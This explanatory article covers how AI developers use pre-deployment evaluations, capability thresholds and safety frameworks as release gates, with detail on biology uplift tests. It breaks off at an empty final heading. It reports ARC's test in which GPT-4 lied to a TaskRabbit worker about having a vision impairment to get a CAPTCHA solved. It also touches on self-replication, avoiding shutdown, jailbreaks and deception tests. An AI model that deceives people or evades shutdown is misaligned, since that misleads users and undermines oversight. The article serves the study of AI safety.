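# Pre-deployment evaluations as release gates for AI models

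## What a release gate is and how the practice began

A release gate is a point in the development of an AI model where someone must review and accept stated evidence about the model before it can go into wider use. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other companies place a gate before the launch of a new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. By then, training is largely finished, testers have submitted their results, and the company has a launch date in mind. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has company leaders approve or reject the advice of an internal safety group; other companies use different procedures. Approval can come with conditions, such as blocking some functions or limiting access to selected customers, while rejection can delay or end the project. Some companies also apply gates to internal deployment, in which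 their own staff and systems use a model before or without a public release.

The harms at issue are extreme. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Most companies check whether a model could contribute to harm on that scale in three ways: by helping with biological weapons, by helping with cyberattacks, or by automating AI research itself, which could create new dangers faster than anyone can check for them. Developers mostly handle bias, misinformation and privacy through other policies.

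### Three kinds of test

A capability evaluation tests the most a model can do, even if it would not normally do it. For example, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a way to test whether a chatbot could help a beginner make a biological weapon. Novices work through a simulation of the core steps, some with the model and some without it, and testers compare the two groups' success rates. The difference is the model's uplift. Testers often use a version trained not to refuse, since refusals would hide what the model can do, and give it tools, good prompts and repeated attempts. This is called elicitation. The developer can release the model with ordinary protections if the uplift is small, but needs stronger ones first if it is large.

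A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when nobody has told it to, such as deceive or exceed its instructions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by METR, a research non-profit that also tests models, includes an example from xAI, the developer of the Grok models. xAI runs MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure, and accepts a model for release if it is dishonest less than half the time, which is a lenient threshold. A bad result on a propensity evaluation gives the developer a reason to retrain the model or limit what it may do unsupervised.

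A safeguard evaluation tests whether refusals, classifiers (programs that screen inputs and outputs), monitoring or access limits stop misuse or misbehaviour. xAI uses a simple version, which requires the model to answer fewer than one in twenty of a set of restricted biology and chemistry questions. A model can have dangerous knowledge and still refuse nearly every request for it, so the developer needs both the capability result and the safeguard result before deciding whether to launch.

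### Thresholds, frameworks and system cards

To base a decision on test results, a developer needs to set a threshold beforehand. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, described in words, at which a developer says it will require stronger safeguards. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry when it can give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered them. No single test measures this ability directly, so developers choose test scores in advance as signs that a model may have reached the capability threshold. These scores are called indicative thresholds. A rule-out is a finding that a model is clearly below the capability threshold. Failing to rule a threshold out is a weaker result than showing that the model has crossed it.

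A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which a developer links capability thresholds to tests, safeguards and decisions. Developers use different names for it (Responsible Scaling Policy at Anthropic, Preparedness Framework at OpenAI, Frontier Safety Framework at Google DeepMind) and revise it often. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of these documents, lists Anthropic's at version 3.1.

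The system card is published later, with the model, and reports the evaluations, the safeguards and the reasons for release. In its *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI explained that it used the word "system" because it meant to cover usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as well as the model. To check whether a company kept to its framework, a reader has to compare the framework with the system card, both of which the company wrote. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the adoption of model cards and system cards as uneven and notes that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

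### General benchmarks and dangerous-capability tests

Launch documents usually also report scores on general benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks on which anyone can compare models. A coding benchmark, for instance, measures the share of programming problems that a model solves. Companies advertise high scores on these benchmarks, but a high score on a test of dangerous capability is a reason to hold the model back or protect it better.

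A dangerous-capability test also differs from a coding benchmark in that it starts from a threat model, an account of who might do harm, by what route, and what currently stops them. The Frontier Model Forum gives lack of laboratory skill as an example of an obstacle. If experts believe that novices fail at biological weapons because they cannot do the laboratory work, testers check whether the model enables them to do it. Outside experts who examined GPT-4 for OpenAI found that it could explain some security flaws in short pieces of source code but did poorly at building working attacks on them, a difference that a coding score would not have shown.

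General benchmarks are still useful in release decisions. If a new model scores consistently below an older one that its developer released safely without special protections, the developer can reasonably infer that the new one is no more dangerous. This gives little help with a model that beats all earlier ones, because there is no stronger, safely released model to compare it with. Benchmarks can also signal when more safety testing is needed. The start-up Magic promised to halt development if its models passed certain benchmark scores before it had adequate dangerous-capability tests ready. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a full assessment once a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo it. The company defined that phrase partly by performance on automated tests, but six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation also met the definition.

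### From GPT-4 to the Seoul commitments

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, it brought in more than 50 outside experts, in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education, to look for dangerous or harmful behaviour. They tested an early version that had few protections and versions closer to the released one. OpenAI published some of the early and launch models' answers side by side. In one example, the early model drafted several comments to persuade someone to join al-Qaeda, while the launch model declined the same request.

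One outside group, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tested for a more speculative risk, that GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers, gather money and resources, and avoid shutdown. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself, then gave it tasks such as phishing a particular person or installing a language model on a new server. In one task, the model wrote to a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer.

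ARC concluded that the GPT-4 versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. However, it never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better, and it could not fine-tune the versions it did have. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement of the launched model would require both access to the final version and fine-tuning. OpenAI released GPT-4 anyway, and had not yet published a framework setting out how a worse result would have affected the launch.

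ARC's evaluation team, which later became METR, proposed a way of making that connection. Anthropic (2023) was the first major developer to adopt it, in a Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy's graded levels are modeled on the biosafety rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. AI Safety Level 1 (ASL-1) covers systems such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 covers models with early signs of dangerous ability, such as one that gives information about biological weapons but is too unreliable to be of practical use. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it shows a low level of autonomy. Each higher level requires stricter security and deployment conditions. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying releases whenever its models advanced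 faster than its ability to meet those requirements. It left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

In its announcement, Anthropic compared the policy with the testing that car and aircraft makers do before a product reaches the market. Its statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit pointed out a limit to the comparison by asking readers to imagine that each new model of car had some chance of developing a dangerous new power. AI developers have to discover what a new model can do, while a car maker knows roughly what a new car can do before the crash tests begin.

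OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* set out four areas of risk (cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy) and four grades, from low to critical. OpenAI would grade each model both without and with its safeguards. It could release only models graded medium or below with safeguards in place, and could further develop only those graded high or below. OpenAI called its estimates of the grades speculative. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, with thresholds called Critical Capability Levels.

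According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), these three were the only detailed policies when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit later that month. The signatories promised to publish their own frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to define in them which risks they would consider intolerable. According to the UK government's announcement, they also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds. Four more companies signed later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies.

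### The rule that the policies share

Under most of the policies, if tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the developer must have certain protections in place. Some of these guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft, and others guard against misuse by people with ordinary access. If the protections are not ready, the developer must hold the model back. The tests therefore have to come early enough to affect that decision and be thorough enough to reveal what the model can do. METR divided this scheme into nine elements and checked which of the twelve policies contained each.

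| Element | Policies that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Oversight of the policy, internal or external | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation during evaluations | 7 |

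The low figure for elicitation is the most worrying in the table. A rule that depends on a test result has no effect if the test misses the ability it is meant to detect, and five companies had not committed to drawing such abilities out.

METR recorded whether a policy contained an element, not how strict that element was. The nine policies with conditions for halting deployment differed in strictness. Meta's policy was not to release a model at its high-risk threshold until mitigations had reduced the risk to moderate. Amazon promised to hold a model back until it had found adequate safeguards. The Emirati company G42 said only that it would restrict deployment, and OpenAI allowed its leaders to accept any remaining risk.

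### From inability to safeguards

A developer can satisfy the rule by arguing either that the model is not capable enough to be dangerous or that its safeguards suffice even if it is. Anthropic provided for both arguments in 2023. It placed Claude 2, its leading model at the time, at ASL-2 because the model did not appear to present a significant risk of catastrophe, so the first argument was enough for the time being. Anthropic said that it would release an ASL-3 model only after thorough red-teaming (attacks on the model by experts acting as misusers) had found no such risk, and it warned that the next generation of models might qualify for ASL-3.

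OpenAI moved from relying on its models' limitations to relying on safeguards in its revised framework of 15 April 2025. Its December 2023 rule already allowed safeguards to lower a model's grade to medium, and OpenAI (2025) still described that rule as current in a February update for the Paris summit. But the company had not yet needed the rule for the gravest risks. In the April framework, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy, and that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity without safeguards. It expected this to change soon. It had judged that the model behind deep research, a tool that carries out long searches and writes up the findings, was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats before safeguards were applied. The new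 framework allowed OpenAI to release a model rated High if safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. The company first applied this to a product in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry.

Anthropic put the change into practice in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards. It applied the stronger protections as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, although it had not established that it had.

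The newer argument needs different evidence because it depends on safeguards, whereas a claim of inability fails if testers overlook an ability. A determined user may get around the safeguards, or a thief may copy the weights and remove them. METR points out that safeguards on deployment work only while the developer keeps the weights secure. The model itself may also work against the measures meant to contain it, so OpenAI looks for propensities of that kind once a model reaches High. Google DeepMind has its staff set all of this out in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A model that has reached one of the company's Critical Capability Levels can be released publicly only after an internal body has judged that case adequate.

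## How a danger is turned into a pass mark

Whether a developer relies on a model's limitations or its safeguards, it first has to decide if the model has reached a capability threshold. The threshold is a description in words, but a test produces a number, so the developer has to work out what score would suggest the model has reached it. The process usually has five steps. The developer starts with a threat model, uses it to describe a capability threshold, picks a safe task that requires similar skills (the proxy task), sets an indicative threshold for scores on that task, and runs the test.

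OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a convenient example because the company publishes the descriptions and many of the numbers. OpenAI was still using the thresholds from version 2, dated April 2025, when it released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers legal requirements in California and the European Union, but OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company has begun rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models are approaching or crossing thresholds it first outlined in 2023.

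### From a feared harm to a description

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible way for AI to cause the harm, and the harm must be severe. It must be new, meaning nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. It must be immediate or impossible to undo. It must also be measurable, so that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for harm.

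The last condition excludes some serious dangers from the process. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research, partly because nobody can fully study them without access to classified information. The framework sets no High or Critical threshold for these weapons, so there is no pass mark for them.

Three categories remain: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each, a model reaches the High threshold if its abilities make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and the Critical threshold if they open a new route. In biology, the High threshold covers models that help novices make known threats. The Critical threshold covers models that help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention.

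These descriptions leave a lot to interpretation. Two experts could easily disagree about what counts as "meaningful" help to a novice. One of the Critical thresholds for self-improvement is more exact. A model reaches it by producing a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. But OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. The acceleration would have been under way for months before anyone could measure it, so the company also needs tests that give earlier signs.

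### From a description to a score

OpenAI bases its biology proxy tasks on the laboratory skills that novices lack. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) stresses the practical knowledge that textbooks leave out, so OpenAI tests whether a model can work out what went wrong in an experiment. One test has 322 virology questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its indicative threshold is 31%, and Astra scored about 56%.

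The threshold concerns what a novice could do with the model's help, while the test measures what the model can answer alone. The Frontier Model Forum lists other ways such a test can mislead. Experts may have picked the wrong obstacle, so a model that fails the test may still help an attacker in some other way. A model that fails with today's tools may pass with next year's. An attacker may also combine two models that make up for each other's weaknesses. Simulating the whole attack with novices avoids guessing which obstacle matters, but it needs volunteers, expert supervision and much more time.

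OpenAI deals with this trade-off by using two types of test. Scalable evaluations are automated tests with indicative thresholds, which OpenAI runs on every model the framework covers before releasing it. OpenAI wanted tests it could run often because it now releases improved models more frequently. Deep dives are slower investigations that check what the automated tests seem to show. They can include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations.

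The automated results go to OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deep dive. If the scores are all below their marks, the group may clear the model without further work. This is efficient, but a dangerous model with misleadingly low scores is less likely to get a closer look than a harmless model with high ones. OpenAI's framework mentions periodic deep dives to validate the automated tests, and these are the main protection against clearing a dangerous model by mistake.

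### Ruling out and ruling in

A rule-out test checks for an ability that a dangerous model would need. A model that fails it probably lacks the dangerous ability, but a model that passes may lack it too. A model that cannot spot mistakes in a laboratory procedure is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through one, but many biologists can spot such mistakes and still could not make a weapon. A rule-in test is close enough to the real harm that passing it is direct evidence of the dangerous ability. In its governance framework, OpenAI acknowledges that some of its evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has.

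Sets of questions are mainly useful for ruling out danger, and they stop being useful once models can answer them, because the developer then knows only that the model might be dangerous. OpenAI has responded by treating a model as having crossed a threshold whenever it cannot rule this out. Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4. In biology, Astra exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of the four tests for the High level, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. OpenAI noted that laboratory studies with novices might eventually change that conclusion.

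Developers now commonly apply safeguards when they "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability, because this lets them act before the slower evidence arrives. Another reason is that missing a dangerous ability does more harm than testing a safe model unnecessarily, as the Frontier Model Forum points out.

Sometimes the slower evidence settles the question. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It paused any internal work on the model that was not yet being done under stricter security requirements, and continued testing. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of turning known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another benchmark from 20 recently disclosed flaws.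 It also had experts test Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, where the model found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached Critical.

The expert tests are strong evidence because finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems is almost exactly what the threshold describes. Testers can safely attack a browser on their own computers, but they cannot make a dangerous pathogen to see whether a model's instructions work. So "cannot rule out" is likely to remain the usual finding in biology.

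Once a developer has acted on that finding and applied the safeguards, it has less reason to pay for the study that would show whether the model needed them. If every new model then gets the same treatment, the threshold no longer shows which models are more dangerous. OpenAI is already considering retiring two of its four High-level biology tests because models may have become too good for them to be informative.

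### Drawing out the model's full ability

A low score can rule out a danger only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. OpenAI aims to approximate what the attackers it anticipates could get the model to do. Its framework calls for the most capable settings and the best available scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through long tasks. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model, since anyone who downloads it could do so.

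The framework also calls for a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, because attackers may be able to get around refusals with basic fine-tuning or with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

How an evaluator counts refusals can decide the result. Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about practical knowledge for making biological weapons, below OpenAI's mark of 80%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The 90% is an upper bound, since Astra would presumably have got some of those questions wrong.

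For its Critical-level biology tests, OpenAI instead used both the ordinary version of Astra and a "helpful-only" version with refusals removed. This measures capability more directly, although the helpful-only version does not always score higher. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, it scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40, and OpenAI reported the higher result.

Even a careful test by a small team may miss abilities that thousands of users draw out after release with better prompts and tools. OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what people may eventually do with a model. The tested version may also differ from the one the company launches. Some developers are working on ways to test an earlier version and check that later changes are small, but the Frontier Model Forum considers these methods unreliable for now.

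For these reasons, developers add a safety margin. They can set the mark below the level that would worry them, treat a result as valid for only a limited time, count refusals as correct answers, or assume a model has crossed the mark when they cannot rule it out.

### Chance, sample size and repeated attempts

Scores also vary by chance. Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards for any model that solves at least 50% of 60 tasks, and a model has a true success rate of 55% on tasks of this type, so it ought to trigger the safeguards. On average it will solve 33 tasks, with a standard deviation of √(60 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 3.9. The chance that it solves 29 or fewer and misses the threshold is about 18%, using the normal approximation to the binomial distribution with a cut-off of 29.5 because the model can solve only whole numbers of tasks. With 240 tasks, the chance of missing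 the threshold falls to about 5%.

The developer could also reduce the risk by lowering the mark to 45%. The table compares the two solutions and adds a second model, whose true success rate is 45%. The developer would prefer not to add safeguards to this second model.

| Illustrative gate | Chance that the 55% model falls below the mark | Chance that the 45% model reaches the mark |
|---|---|---|
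| 60 tasks, mark at 50% | 18% | 26% |
| 240 tasks, mark at 50% | 5% | 7% |
| 60 tasks, mark at 45% | 5% | 55% |

Lowering the mark flags the more capable model as reliably as quadrupling the number of tasks does, but it also flags the less capable one more than half the time. A developer that cannot add more tasks has to choose between missing the more capable model more often and wrongly flagging the less capable one more often.

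The calculation assumes that success on one task is independent of success on another, which is often untrue. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 156 questions, arranged in groups of three that each cover one laboratory procedure. A model that understands a procedure may get all three right, so the test gives less information than 156 unrelated questions would. This matters much more when a score is close to the pass mark than when it is far away, as Astra's was on the virology questions.

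The number of attempts allowed per task can have an even larger effect. If a model solves a task 5% of the time on any one try, the chance that it fails 20 independent tries in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so it has about a 64% chance of solving the task at least once. If every task in the test were like this and the mark were 50%, the model would fall far below the mark with one try per task and probably exceed it with 20.

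The right measure of success depends on the threat. A hacker can often run an attack, see that it failed and easily try again, so it is reasonable to count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once. A novice with 20 different sets of laboratory instructions may have no way to tell which one is correct, and each attempt takes time and materials, so the success rate on a single try is more informative. Real attempts are also rarely independent, because a model that lacks essential knowledge may fail all 20 times for the same reason.

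Testers use both measures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had an average success rate of 59% on one set of cyber tasks and, on another set, solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once. A reader who mistook the second figure for an average would greatly overestimate the model's reliability.

### Who chooses the mark

OpenAI chooses the tests, the marks and the amount of elicitation for the models it wants to release, although it consults outside experts. Marks are most often based on the performance of human experts. The 31% mark for virology comes from a SecureBio study in which 36 experts answered 22.1% of the questions correctly on average. The 78th percentile was 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded up to estimate the 80th percentile score.

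The reasoning is that a model well below expert level has not yet replaced the expert a novice would need. This is sensible for ruling out a danger, but it assumes that help becomes dangerous only when it approaches expert quality. A model somewhat worse than a leading virologist could still greatly help someone who knows no virologists. The marks also depend on small numbers of people. Only about seven of the 36 experts are above the 80th percentile. Another of OpenAI's marks is based on a group of 12, so the scores of two or three people largely determine it.

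OpenAI has less evidence for setting marks at the Critical level, which concerns whether a model could help experts design something new. It says setting marks for its three newest tests was difficult. For the protein test, it chose 0.60, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.40. The mark is also 0.60 on an older test of predicting whether variants of a virus's outer shell will assemble properly, and Astra scored 0.528. OpenAI says it based that mark on guidance from internal and external experts. If that mark had been 0.50, Astra would have exceeded one of the marks for the Critical level, at which the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

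A better basis for the pass mark would be a study in which novices attempt a realistic simulation. Developers could then see which scores on the inexpensive test correspond to real improvements in what people can do. The Frontier Model Forum recommends using such data where it exists, and otherwise relying on expert judgement with a safety margin.

### Fixed numbers or judgement

The main argument for a fixed number is that it binds the developer in advance. A company that sees a worrying result a week before launch has a strong incentive to decide that the test was flawed or the mark too strict. If it has already published the mark and promised to act on it, outsiders can see whether it kept its word.

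OpenAI's indicative thresholds do not bind it in this way. Under the framework, the final determination reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of version 2, praised the clearer structure but expressed moderate concern about the thresholds. It also objected that the sections on safeguards did not state how confident OpenAI had to be in those safeguards, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

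A pass mark constrains a developer even less if the developer can change it. In the Astra system card, OpenAI introduced three new Critical-level tests and their preliminary pass marks alongside the model's scores. It said that it had been working on replacing its older tests before it began testing Astra, and that it expects to revise the new marks as it learns more. Both are reasonable, but a reader cannot confirm from the card that OpenAI chose the marks before it saw the scores. OpenAI could have solved this by publishing the marks before testing began.

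The argument for judgement is that the scores are weak proxies for the danger. For example, Astra exceeded the mark on three of the four High-level biology tests. On the fourth, which involves correcting errors in published laboratory procedures, it scored 45% against a mark of 54%, even with refusals counted as correct. A strict rule would have cleared the model if it treated all four skills as necessary for the danger, but required safeguards if it treated any one high score as enough to raise concern. The framework has no formula for combining the results, so OpenAI used its judgement and chose the more cautious answer.

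Judgement is also needed when a test is faulty, or when experts notice a danger that no test covers. But the same discretion would let a company under pressure explain away a high score. One way to limit this would be to let reviewers use judgement only to add caution. A score above the mark would always require safeguards, and reviewers could also demand them for a model that scored below it. OpenAI's framework is less strict, since its Safety Advisory Group can respond to a high score by asking for a deep dive before it decides.

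## Tests of chemical and biological weapons uplift

Since nobody can safely test whether a model helps people make a real weapon, developers rely on indirect evidence, ranging from question sets that a computer can mark overnight to laboratory trials that take months. Most of this evidence concerns biology. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that the company prioritises biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole chemical and biological category, because biological threats could be more severe than chemical ones. A model unusually good at chemistry might therefore get too little scrutiny.

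Tests for nuclear and radiological weapons uplift need a different arrangement because much of the important knowledge is classified. A company's own staff cannot write realistic questions or judge whether the answers are correct, so developers often work with government specialists with security clearance. Outsiders learn little about the results.

### Question sets

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio, is the best-known of the cheap tests. It gives the model problems from laboratory work to solve. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the VCT covers methods and troubleshooting that could serve good or bad purposes, but excludes explicitly hazardous material. SecureBio also has a private test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, on pathogens that experts selected for their potential use as weapons.

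A test's format can hide progress between models. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on an early version of the VCT, the same as its older o1 model, when each had to pick one correct answer per question. SecureBio later required the models to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that scores on the easier format may have reached their ceiling.

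Models already score above the human baselines too, so beating experts on these questions is weak evidence of danger. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set its VCT threshold at the average expert score of 22.1%, which the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already exceeded. GPT-4o scored above the human average of 40% on OpenAI's 350-question version, but OpenAI never treated the model as High in biology.

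The questions also leave out much of a novice's difficulty. The question writer has already identified the problem and described it in precise technical language. A novice in a laboratory would have to do that alone, and then carry out the solution by hand.

### Written answers and design tasks

OpenAI's long-form questions test whether a model can combine what it knows. They cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Another model grades the answers against a detailed rubric, and OpenAI checked that model's grading against a biosecurity expert's.

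Anthropic tested its models on 33 biological weapons questions written by staff at the consultancy Deloitte, and used human graders to score the answers. Its threshold was for a model to match or beat experts on 27 questions. Opus 4 did better than experts on 17, and two earlier Claude models did so on 18. Anthropic considered the scoring unreliable because of the human grading, so the small decline is weak evidence that Opus 4 was less capable.

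Other tasks combine design work with planning a laboratory procedure. On one of these, from SecureBio, Opus 4 scored 0.83 out of 1 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.55. Anthropic said that Opus 4's results increased its concern. Another test checks whether a model can design genetic material that is usable and evades DNA suppliers' screening, and the models met one requirement or the other but never both.

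Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on a set of unusual biology problems and reached 0.81 when only the best of 30 attempts at each question counted. Anthropic relied on the average because an attacker could not tell which answers were right.

### Expert red-teaming

Experts can ask follow-up questions and look for dangers nobody thought to put in a test. For ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code, two SecureBio virologists spent about ten hours probing what it knew and what it would help with. They found it better than earlier models at locating information in obscure publications. Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with a version that almost never refused. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10.

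The same seven experts reported that the model still gave incorrect details that could set back a person with some experience by months and cost them thousands of dollars. They thought the model would most help graduate students and researchers from other fields, who already had laboratory experience and judgement.

Questioning by experts provides richer evidence than a score, but it usually involves few people and little time. Anthropic had one specialist question several versions of Opus 4 over two days to assess whether it could help experts design new biological threats. Experts are also poor stand-ins for novices because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so their estimates of how much a novice would benefit are partly guesswork.

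### Planning trials and Claude Opus 4

A planning trial measures uplift directly. For Opus 4, Anthropic had people draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some without access to Claude and others using a version of Claude with its safeguards removed, and then compared the plans. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the groups had 8 to 10 participants and up to two days. Everyone could use basic internet resources, and Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. Of the seven companies the institute compared, only Anthropic had conducted a human uplift trial.

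The participants with Opus 4 produced plans that scored 2.53 times as high as the control group's, according to Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, described the improvement over both Google search and earlier models as "significantly greater" in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

The 2.53 ratio compares the quality of written plans. Nobody tried to carry one out, so the trial cannot show that people with Opus 4 would be 2.53 times as likely to succeed. The groups were also so small that one or two unusually good or bad plans could change the result considerably.

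Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold for these weapons concerned whether a model could substantially help people with a basic scientific or technical education. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* explains that, because test results had improved, the company "could no longer confidently rule out" that Opus 4 could provide this help, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Sonnet 4 was released at the same time under the less strict ASL-2 rules.

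This decision was easier because Anthropic had already prepared the safeguards. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started work on them early because it expected that a model might soon need them, although Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not. Without them, Anthropic would have had to respond to the same uncertain result by either delaying the launch or arguing that the evidence was too weak to act on.

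### ChatGPT agent and the precautionary "High"

OpenAI faced a similar decision two months later, but its test results were less striking. ChatGPT agent was about as capable as o3 or slightly better on most tests.

| Test | Expert score | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% on average | Above the average, but no better than earlier models |
| Fixing faulty laboratory procedures | 42% median, 54% consensus | Below both, but the best of the models compared |
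| Practical knowledge of biological threats | 63% at the 80th percentile, 80% consensus | Between the two |

ChatGPT agent's clearest improvement over o3 was in finding information. SecureBio chose ten very difficult questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent had reached the High threshold. It applied the designation anyway because its earlier models had already been close to the threshold and this one was slightly better. OpenAI reasoned that successive small improvements could bring a model to the threshold even if none looked important by itself.

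This is a sensible way to deal with gradual progress, because a developer that compares each model only with the last one may never see a large enough change to act. But the reasoning is hard to reverse, since it also applies to any later model of similar or greater ability. The system card for OpenAI's next major model, *GPT-5*, repeats the explanation almost word for word.

The launch then depended on safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and the model responded safely to about 88% of a set of difficult prompts from biology experts. An automated filter detected conversations about biology and passed them to a second model, which blocked dangerous answers. In tests, the filter caught 96% of biology content. On a set of especially hard examples, the second model caught about 84% of the dangerous content, but about a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI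 accepted these false alarms to catch more of the dangerous requests, and planned to ban people who kept making them.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do real laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and AI models (77 people). The second group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. All participants first had four hours of training in using AI models.

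They then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025, to complete five tasks. The tasks used harmless materials and together represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants worked alone. They were told what to achieve but not how, and had to choose their own supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group had produced each result.

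The researchers had decided in advance to measure how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

The models may still have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the four main tasks, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group.

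Since so few people completed the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI assistance made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, 0.74 to 2.62, ranges from a moderate reduction in success to more than a doubling. The model gave an 86% probability that AI assistance helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

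#### Did the benchmarks overstate the danger?

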